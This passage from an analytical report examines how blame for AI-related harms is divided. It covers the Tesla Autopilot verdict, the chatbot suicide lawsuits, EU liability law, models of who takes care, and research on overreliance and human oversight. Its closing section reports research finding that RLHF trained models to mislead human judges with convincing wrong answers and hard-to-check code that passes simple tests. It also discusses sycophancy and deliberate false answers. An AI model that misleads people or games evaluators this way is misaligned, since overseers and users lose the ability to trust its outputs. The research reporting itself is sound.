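The jury valued the claimants' losses, and the court then multiplied each amount by Tesla's percentage of the fault. The jury's totals for the parents and for Angulo are in a report by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and the amounts in the judgment are in Tesla's motion.

| Claimant | Compensatory damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| One parent of Benavides Leon | $35 million | $11.55 million |
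| Her other parent | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that he was not a defendant and will not pay that share. The claimants keep whatever he paid them in the earlier settlement, but that amount is confidential. Under the older rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm, Tesla would have owed up to $129 million. Dividing the damages therefore means that the victims, rather than Tesla, bear the loss if a careless driver cannot pay his share.

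The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Jurors could award them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The fault percentages did not reduce the punitive damages, so Tesla owes $242.57 million, about 82% of it punitive.

Before the trial, Tesla refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). If the jury had awarded only compensation, refusing would have saved Tesla about $17 million. Because the jury also awarded punitive damages, refusing cost Tesla much more than settling would have.

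### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

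The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for including one safety technology without adding several more. They say manufacturers will leave such technology out if that is the law. The concern is reasonable for automatic braking, which a company might drop if it had to work in every crash. It is less convincing for restricting the feature to certain roads, because a manufacturer could reduce its liability by offering it only where it is designed to work. The claimants' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told CBT News that the verdict was an indictment of Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment", not of autonomous vehicles as a whole.

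Much of the appeal is about the $200 million. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant", and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use.

| Compensatory figure | Limit at three times | Is $200 million allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share, $42.57 million | $127.71 million | No |
| The full loss, $129 million | $387 million | Yes |

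Tesla supports the lower limit with the example of a defendant that is 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss and so owes $3,000 in compensation. If the limit used the full loss, that defendant could face $900,000 in punitive damages, 300 times its share. The example is persuasive, but the lower limit is odd too, because a company's maximum punishment for the same misconduct would fall whenever somebody else had also been careless. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, supports the lower limit if the court does not throw out the verdict or the punitive damages altogether. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than $42.57 million.

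The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that punitive damages should be unavailable if a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or bore less of the fault than a third party. The last condition is hard to defend, because a percentage of fault compares two parties without measuring how badly either behaved. A company could be grossly negligent and still be assigned 33% of the fault if the driver behaved worse.

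Industry standards are a stronger ground for appeal. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Autopilot complied with industry standards. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was materially identical and that federal courts must follow the state court's reading of Florida law. The punitive damages therefore look more likely to be overturned than the finding that Tesla was partly responsible.

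The $200 million in punitive damages may reflect more than Autopilot's design, because the jury also heard accusations that Tesla had hidden data from the crash. In its motion, Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, who said on a podcast that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, though she was not on the jury. Tesla said its failure to provide the data earlier was a mistake. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations involving the data.

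### Can a chatbot be a defective product?

Courts first have to decide whether product liability applies to a chatbot. It covers cars, which are clearly products, but people usually can't bring such claims over the ideas in a book.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court after her fourteen-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI companion chatbot, died by suicide. She alleged that the app was defective, partly because it did not properly check users' ages and because its characters seemed human. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the design claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it.

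That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that seems human, because the chatbot's design works through the words it produces. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury examined the question, and the case gives no guidance on how to divide fault between a chatbot's developer and its user.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the developer blamed the user more directly. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its design choices encouraged him to depend on the chatbot. In its formal response that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to it. The company cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass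 safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

OpenAI's terms have the same weakness as Tesla's instructions about roads. Banning a use is evidence that the company expected it, and a court could ask why the product allowed it. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI because ChatGPT gave it during the conversations, but it also raises the question of what a safer design would have done after the first few warnings failed. A percentage of fault seems a poor way to describe the conduct of a child in crisis, even if the law permits one.

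A lawsuit filed in July 2026 alleges harm from ChatGPT's health advice. Because the complaint is about what the answers said, the case is closer to the usual combination of hallucination and overreliance, and it may be harder to treat as the kind of design claim that Judge Conway allowed.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled part of this question in law. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later, through an update or the system's continued learning, while the manufacturer still controls the system.

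The directive is less favourable to Tesla's and OpenAI's arguments. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's preamble says this includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. The preamble adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive also distinguishes between a careless victim and a careless third party. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. If somebody else was partly at fault, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that person under national law. Applied to the Miami jury's figures, this rule would make Tesla liable for the full $129 million in compensation, and Tesla could then try to recover part of it from McGee. If McGee had been injured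 and had sued, a court could have awarded him little or nothing.

These rules will not cover every wrong answer from a chatbot. Their preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A claimant could reply that the software produced the answer, so a dangerous answer shows a defect in the software. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because a newspaper only carries an author's advice, but courts have yet to decide.

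The directive also covers only some losses, mainly death, injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data. Someone who loses only money, as Jake Moffatt did when he relied on Air Canada's chatbot, would need another kind of claim. So would the customers whose records leaked from the online shop, because the directive does not cover a breach of privacy alone.

### What does 67% measure?

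The Miami jury's percentages are hard to interpret as measurements of how much each party caused the crash, because the harm needed both causes. If the jury was right that Autopilot's defects contributed, the crash would probably not have happened without them, and it certainly would not have happened if McGee had been watching the road. Removing either cause prevents the whole crash, so by that measure each party is 100% responsible.

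The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to make the shares add up to 100%. It is calculated by adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. When a crash needs two causes, the first adds nothing and the second adds the entire crash. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 50%. This method would give a murderer the same share as someone who carelessly left a gate unlocked, which suggests that juries are measuring something other than causal contribution.

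The percentages could instead express how much each party raised the chance of a crash. Looking at the floor while speeding towards a junction probably raised the risk more than the lack of a longer lockout did. But estimating the effect of a longer lockout would require data on similar drivers with and without one, and the verdict did not come with any such calculation.

Blame explains the numbers better. McGee knew the road, broke the speed limit and ignored several warnings, so most people would probably blame him more than a company that sold him an imperfect system. Experiments also suggest that people blame a human driver more than the machine when both make mistakes. However, blame does not fit the legal claims well, because the claimants relied on strict liability, under which Tesla could be liable without having been careless. The jury had to compare one party's reckless driving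 with the other's defective product without a common unit for measuring them.

The split may also have been a compromise. The jurors took less than a day to agree, and 67% and 33% are two thirds and one third, rounded. One juror might have thought mostly about causes and another about who deserved punishment. They did not have to explain their reasoning, so nobody can tell what share they would have given Tesla if the lockout had lasted an hour.

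The percentage is still useful as a practical compromise because it lets a court hold McGee mainly responsible without excusing Tesla for a design that let him use Autopilot again minutes after it had locked him out. It should not be read as a finding that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. With the same 33%, the victims could recover $42.57 million under Florida's rule or $129 million under the European one, while an injured driver could recover nothing in most American states.

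## How does the assignment of blame change which safeguards get built?

When a jury divides blame by percentage, it decides who pays for an accident that has already happened. Economists who study accidents are more interested in how expecting to pay changes what people do beforehand. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Expecting to pay for wrong answers gives a developer a reason to improve its model, or a user a reason to check the answers.

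Jointly caused harms are more complicated because both parties can help prevent them. The economist Steven Shavell modelled such accidents, in which each party decides how much care to take and pays for it.

### Who takes care under each rule?

Suppose that acting on an AI system's wrong answer would cost a user 100. The developer can spend 2 to make errors rarer, and the user can spend 3 to check the answer. All the numbers are invented.

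| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 |
| User only | 3 | 6% | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 1% | 1 | 6 |

If only one of them could act, it should be the developer, whose 2 removes 5 of expected loss. But the total is lowest when both take care, so choosing a single party to blame leaves some avoidable harm. What each party does depends on the liability rule:

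- If the user bears all losses, the developer gains nothing by taking care and spends nothing. The user compares 10 with 9 and checks. The total is 9.
- If the developer bears all losses, the user gets full compensation and has no reason to check. The developer compares 10 with 7 and spends the 2. The total is 7.
- If the developer pays unless the user was careless, a user who skips the check has to bear the loss herself, so she checks. The developer then compares an expected loss of 6 with a cost of 3, and takes care too. The total is 6.

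The third rule can also be reversed, so that the developer pays only if it was careless. Both parties still take care, and the two rules differ only in who bears the remaining expected loss of 1. In this model, then, both parties take care as long as each would lose money by being careless. Who pays for accidents that nobody could sensibly have prevented is mostly a question of fairness and insurance.

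Dividing the loss by percentages can produce the worst result if the percentages are fixed in advance. Suppose the user always bears 67% and the developer 33%, the split in the Miami verdict against Tesla. Checking would cost the user 3 but save her only 2.68, and taking care would cost the developer 2 but save it only 1.65. Neither would do it, and the total loss would be 10. Real comparative fault avoids this as long as jurors assign little or no fault to a careful party, which requires them to recognise care.

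Jurors might also change how they divide fault to avoid a harsh result, such as the bar on claims by people who bear most of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the last phase of their experiment by giving mock jurors a live calculator that showed how much each party would pay. Few jurors moved anyone across a legal threshold after seeing the amounts. An earlier study by Best and Donohue, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that real juries in states with such a bar were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault. That study was observational, so other differences between the states could explain its result.

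The contract between a company and its users often sets the starting point for who is liable. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six made users liable for the outputs, and none accepted liability as the provider. This rule costs 9 in the example. However, courts may refuse to enforce such terms, and they cannot bind an injured third party.

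### Where the model breaks down

Making users bear the losses would do less damage if they could tell which products were safe. In the example, a careful developer lowers the user's expected costs from 9 to 4. A user who knew this would pay up to 5 extra for the safer system, and the developer could provide it for 2. Competition would then lead developers to build the safeguard without any lawsuit. But few users can compare the error rates of two chatbots on the questions they will ask. They may also misjudge the risk. A user who thinks the chance of harm is 2% when it is 10% expects to lose 2 and will not spend 3 on checking.

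Injured third parties cannot protect themselves by checking or by paying for a better product. If the shop and the developer owed nothing for the leaked customer records, their only financial reason to prevent the leak would be to protect their reputations.

Defendants who cannot pay are another problem. If the developer spends 2 on its safeguard, the chance of harm falls by five percentage points. A company with less than 40 to lose saves less than 2 from that reduction, so it will skip the safeguard and go bankrupt if the harm occurs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover their full damages from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims from bankrupt defendants and give wealthy deployers a strong reason to be careful. It could also be harsh, because a defendant with 1% of the fault might have to pay almost everything.

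The user's check can also become less effective. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that the people operating an AI system can prevent less harm when the system is more autonomous or the developer knows more about it than they do, so developers should carry more of the liability. If an agent acts before the user sees anything, her check provides no protection. This only partly supports blaming the developer, because the deployer may have let the agent act without review.

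Most AI products involve more than Shavell's two parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists data providers, model providers, application developers, deployers, tool providers and human supervisors, and warns that any party with nothing to lose will invest too little in prevention. It argues that the supervisor who approves the last step is currently exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty retrieval or memory system is not. It also says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in each part of such a system. A 2026 Colorado law partly does this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides liability between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to their relative fault.

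### Better outputs

A company that blames the model will try to reduce the number of wrong answers. One way to do this is retrieval, which is attractive mainly because it requires no effort from the user. But the legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations used retrieval and still made errors.

Developers can also train a model to abstain, which means declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. It is difficult to identify the questions a model would get wrong, but if it declined half of them and people accepted the remaining errors as often as before, the harm would fall by half.

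Xu and colleagues tried to pass GPT-5-mini's doubtful answers to people, but the model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which ones needed help. Together, the model and people got 69.3% of the questions right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between the two could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's score. A model that abstained based on the same confidence scores would probably withhold many correct answers.

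### Warnings and training

A company that blames users for AI failures will warn them to be careful. Warnings are easy to add, and in the chatbot cases the companies that displayed them prominently won. One might therefore expect chatbots to give more warnings over time.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found the opposite for medical questions. In early 2025, the researchers put 500 questions based on common internet searches to models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, three times each. They counted the answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

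| Year of the model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were badly distributed. It added them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal.

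Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a model could score zero and still advise every patient to see one. They also used the companies' developer interfaces, so they would have missed a warning printed below the chat box on a website.

The paper reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match the paper's own breakdown. Google's 2025 model added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. Disclaimers did become less common in the other companies' models, but the overall decline was smaller than reported.

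The more accurately a model read the images, the less often it gave a disclaimer (a correlation of −0.64). This may be sensible, since people soon learn to ignore a warning attached to answers that are nearly always right. It also means disclaimers become rarer as errors become harder to notice. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the disclaimers changed what anyone did, so the effect of losing them is unknown.

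European law has also weakened its training requirement. The EU's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support such learning, mainly because the stricter duty burdened small companies. The explanation for the change does not discuss whether trained staff catch more errors.

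A small study hints that training people to question a model may rarely change their final answers. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people, several of them experts, answered questions with ChatGPT's help. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they ultimately agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. The researchers then showed them prompts for challenging the model, such as asking why its answer might be wrong, and had them repeat the tasks. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

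### Explanations, sources and doubt

Designers who blame the interface try to make errors easier to see. They might show the model's reasoning, but this can make people trust the model more instead of helping them notice its errors.

The second part of the same study was a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to three sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

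| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second could be chance if taken alone. Explanations also made people more confident in their answers, including wrong ones.

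Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Only about 28% of people who saw sources without an explanation clicked on any, and the benefit might have been larger if more had. However, these sources were real and mostly accurate, and a chatbot's citations are not always.

An interface can increase overreliance and still be worth having. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in this experiment. Adding explanations to the sources would lead them to accept about 62 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 14 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The harm is clearly not that large for a quiz, but it may be for a drug dose.

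A system can express doubt about an answer instead of explaining it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI introduced its answers with first-person phrases such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Expressions of doubt help only if the model uses them mostly when it is wrong, and the confidence scores in the experiment by Xu and colleagues would have been a poor basis for deciding when to use them.

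Forced reflection goes further by making people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, and another made them wait for it. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

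Those ratings are a commercial problem because a developer that annoys its customers may lose them to a competitor. Errors that customers fail to catch cost the developer nothing if the customers bear the losses. Liability could give the developer a financial reason to prevent those errors, but it could also lead the developer to choose a cheaper response, such as a longer disclaimer in the terms of service.

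### Permissions, confirmation and undo

If the deployment is to blame, the remedy is to limit what a wrong output can do. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. If staff must confirm each action and they approve 60% of the harmful ones, 30 go through. If they start approving out of habit and the rate rises to 90%, 45 go through. A permission rule that blocks 80% of the harmful actions lets 10 through, however tired or trusting the staff are.

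These numbers are also invented, and they don't include a drawback of permissions. A shop that blocks every package less than a month old will stop many malicious packages that copy an invented name, but its programmers will also wait longer for some genuine updates, including urgent security fixes. Confirmation is more flexible because a person can make exceptions. It suits rare and serious actions, such as deleting a database, better than routine ones that people approve dozens of times a day.

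An undo function can limit the damage from reversible actions if somebody notices in time, though it does not reduce the number of harmful actions. OWASP's lists include these measures alongside the others, but only the deployer can put most of them in place. A company that blames its model or its staff for an incident may never consider them.

### Do people check better systems less?

The four kinds of safeguard affect one another, because people adjust to the system they use. In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong and people accepted 60% of those, which led to 30 harmful acts. If the developer cut the error rate to 2% and people behaved as before, there would be 12. If people had come to trust the model more and accepted 90% of its wrong answers, there would be 18, which is 50% more than the developer expected.

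The improvement is still worth having in this case. Even if people accepted every wrong answer, there would be only 20 harmful acts. If people initially accept 60% of errors, growing trust cannot cancel out an improvement that removes more than 40% of the errors. But the benefit could be lost if people used the better model more, or used it for decisions where a mistake does more harm. At a 90% acceptance rate, about 1,670 answers would bring the number of harmful acts back to 30.

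Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) provides evidence that people check better systems less. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with an AI's help. Recruiters who had the higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the applications and more often just followed its recommendation. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters who had the worse AI, so in this experiment the loss of attention outweighed the better advice. The experiment covered only one task and predates current chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the problem to grow because a more capable model's remaining errors look more convincing, but they don't measure this.

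Checking less can be reasonable. If a better model lowered the user's expected loss to 2, she would be foolish to keep spending 3 on checks. Users can therefore reasonably be expected to check less as the model improves, and the same lapse may count as overreliance with an old model but not with a new one. The danger is that people reduce their checking more than the improvement justifies.

Developers can instead take fewer precautions when they expect users to catch errors. *Generative AI in Medicine* (2024) warns that accountability may disappear if clinicians count on the tool to be accurate while its developer counts on clinicians to vet it. Each then skips its own precaution because it assumes the other has taken one.

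### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to watch the system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal justice.

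The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work.

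None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

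Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it makes the wrong party responsible for addressing automation bias, or at least only one of the right ones. Article 14 puts the duty on developers, who control the interface and instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the deployer controls. A separate article requires deployers to choose competent overseers and support them, but it doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control.

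They also expect some developers to treat the duty as a notice requirement and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision seldom proves that an overseer was biased, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with on questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) agrees that ordinary compliance tests do not suit a requirement like this. Developers might even go too far and encourage overseers to reject good advice, since those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected rather than the developer.

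*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human appears to be in charge, and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and companies behind an algorithm to the front-line staff who operate it.

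In the two-party model, such a rule puts the loss on someone whose care makes no difference. The overseer can be blamed but cannot prevent much, and the developer and the agency have less reason to act because someone else is already responsible. A legal requirement could therefore create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives Green some support, because people were right and the model wrong on few questions. But the participants were paid non-experts, and a trained asylum officer may have information about a case that no model has. A stop button can also help someone who could not have corrected the system's answer. Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed form works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt the algorithm. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a similar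 demand if regulators insist on test results instead of a description of the overseer's duties.

### Design changes that followed blame

The economic model predicts that liability will change what companies build. Showing that it did so in a particular case is harder, because companies improve their products for many reasons and rarely say which one was decisive.

A court order is the clearest kind of evidence because we can be certain that it caused the safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, but required written warnings about the score's limitations to accompany it. This kind of safeguard follows from worrying about the user, since it gave judges more advice on how to read the score and left the program unchanged.

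Aesthetify repaired its chatbot after the consumer association complained and before any court had ruled. The complaint was very likely the reason, given that order of events and how narrow the repair was.

Timing alone is weaker evidence that blame changes safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It had announced the controls on the day of the lawsuit, so it may have started work on them earlier. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Megan Garcia's case was pending. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, which suggests that public blame mattered, but outsiders can't separate the lawsuit's effect from the publicity's.

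A regulator brought about a design change to Tesla's Autopilot before any jury did. After a two-year investigation by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. A software update added more alerts and suspended Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, similar to the longer lockout that the Miami jury later heard about. The agency looked at crashes across the whole fleet and treated inattention as something the design should prevent, instead of asking how much each driver was to blame. Four months after the recall, it opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

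## How should alignment taxonomies record harms with joint causes?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field group risks partly so that they can match each group with safeguards, which means that a harm with no clear group may get none. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the four areas that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses:

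- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system's outputs directly cause harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from the way several people, organisations or systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

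### Where does trusted false output belong?

None of these definitions covers a person who wrongly believes the system. One example is the programmer who installed a malicious package because a coding assistant had invented its name. She meant no harm, so she did not misuse the assistant. The assistant presumably did not know that the name was false, so its part counts as a mistake. Her part is not a structural risk either, even though the harm needed several parties. A more careful programmer or a better-controlled assistant would have prevented the theft, and the definition excludes any harm that one such change would have prevented, however many other causes it had.

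The category therefore depends on what the system knew. For example, Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong and that pass scrutiny by human overseers. If the system did not know they were wrong, the same answers would be a mistake, even if they did the same damage. The difference matters to developers because more knowledge might fix a model's ignorance but not its deception. In both cases, the overseers needed a better way to check the answers.

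Their idea of knowing is broad enough to include a learned "instinctive" bias and cases in which training has taught a model to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. A model that learned in training to habitually tell people what they want to hear would probably count as misaligned, even if it never planned to deceive anyone.

The division applies to AI harms in general, but the safety plan based on it covers only harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. They say that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, and that a mixed case should get safeguards from every area it touches. This is good advice for jointly caused harms, but the safeguards they list for mistakes don't help users recognise wrong answers. Those safeguards are more capable models,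 automatic checks on an AI's actions, gradual release and avoiding extremely high-stakes settings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both the model's error and the person's reliance on it, but in different places. It treats invented information as a malfunction and automation bias as a systemic risk to human autonomy, so readers have to notice for themselves that one event can involve both.

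A survey of experts suggests that the choice of category can affect how serious a harm seems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 experts considered the 24 risks in the MIT domain taxonomy, which lists false information and overreliance separately. False information ranked fifth for expected severity over the next five years, and overreliance ranked 20th.

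An AI-invented citation that a lawyer relies on fits both definitions, so it could belong to the fifth most severe risk or the 20th. But the ranks apply to whole categories, and false information includes much more than chatbot errors. Experts also rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so different people rated the two categories. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been considering harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

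### How training can make people rely on wrong answers

A model's error is easiest to separate from a user's misplaced trust when the two have different causes. Sometimes they share a cause, because the way a developer trains a model can affect how readily people believe it.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The training therefore rewards approval, which depends on three quantities:

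approval rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *a* is the share of right answers that raters approve, and *b* is the share of wrong answers they approve. Training can increase the approval rate by raising any of the three, but only a higher *p* makes the model more accurate. When the model cannot find the right answer, it can gain approval only by raising *b*. If users judge answers roughly as the raters do, *b* is also the acceptance rate in the formula for expected harm.

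One way to raise *b* is to agree with what the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. If raters tend to prefer answers that support their own views, the second model learns this preference and the first model learns to satisfy it. Another way to raise *b* is to argue more convincingly for a wrong answer, even when the user has no opinion.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the second possibility with two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer, and the other wrote programs. To compare the models' work before and after RLHF, the researchers had 35 experienced readers judge the answers, with three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs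 that the judges accepted on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. It also gives the share of all their judgements that were mistaken.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions; general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
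| Programming; two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. The judges had not become careless, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests people wrote. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

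Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. At the first acceptance rate in the table, people would accept about 21 of the wrong answers before the training and about 33 after it. The change in training caused all 12 of the additional acceptances. The users were no less careful and the model made no more errors, but a database that recorded only the users' part would show 12 more cases of overreliance.

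The experiment has limits. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the judges were short of time. In the programming task, the researchers built in the weak check themselves by rewarding the model for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. When they instead rewarded models for output that was actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was rewarding an imperfect judgement of correctness, not reinforcement learning itself.

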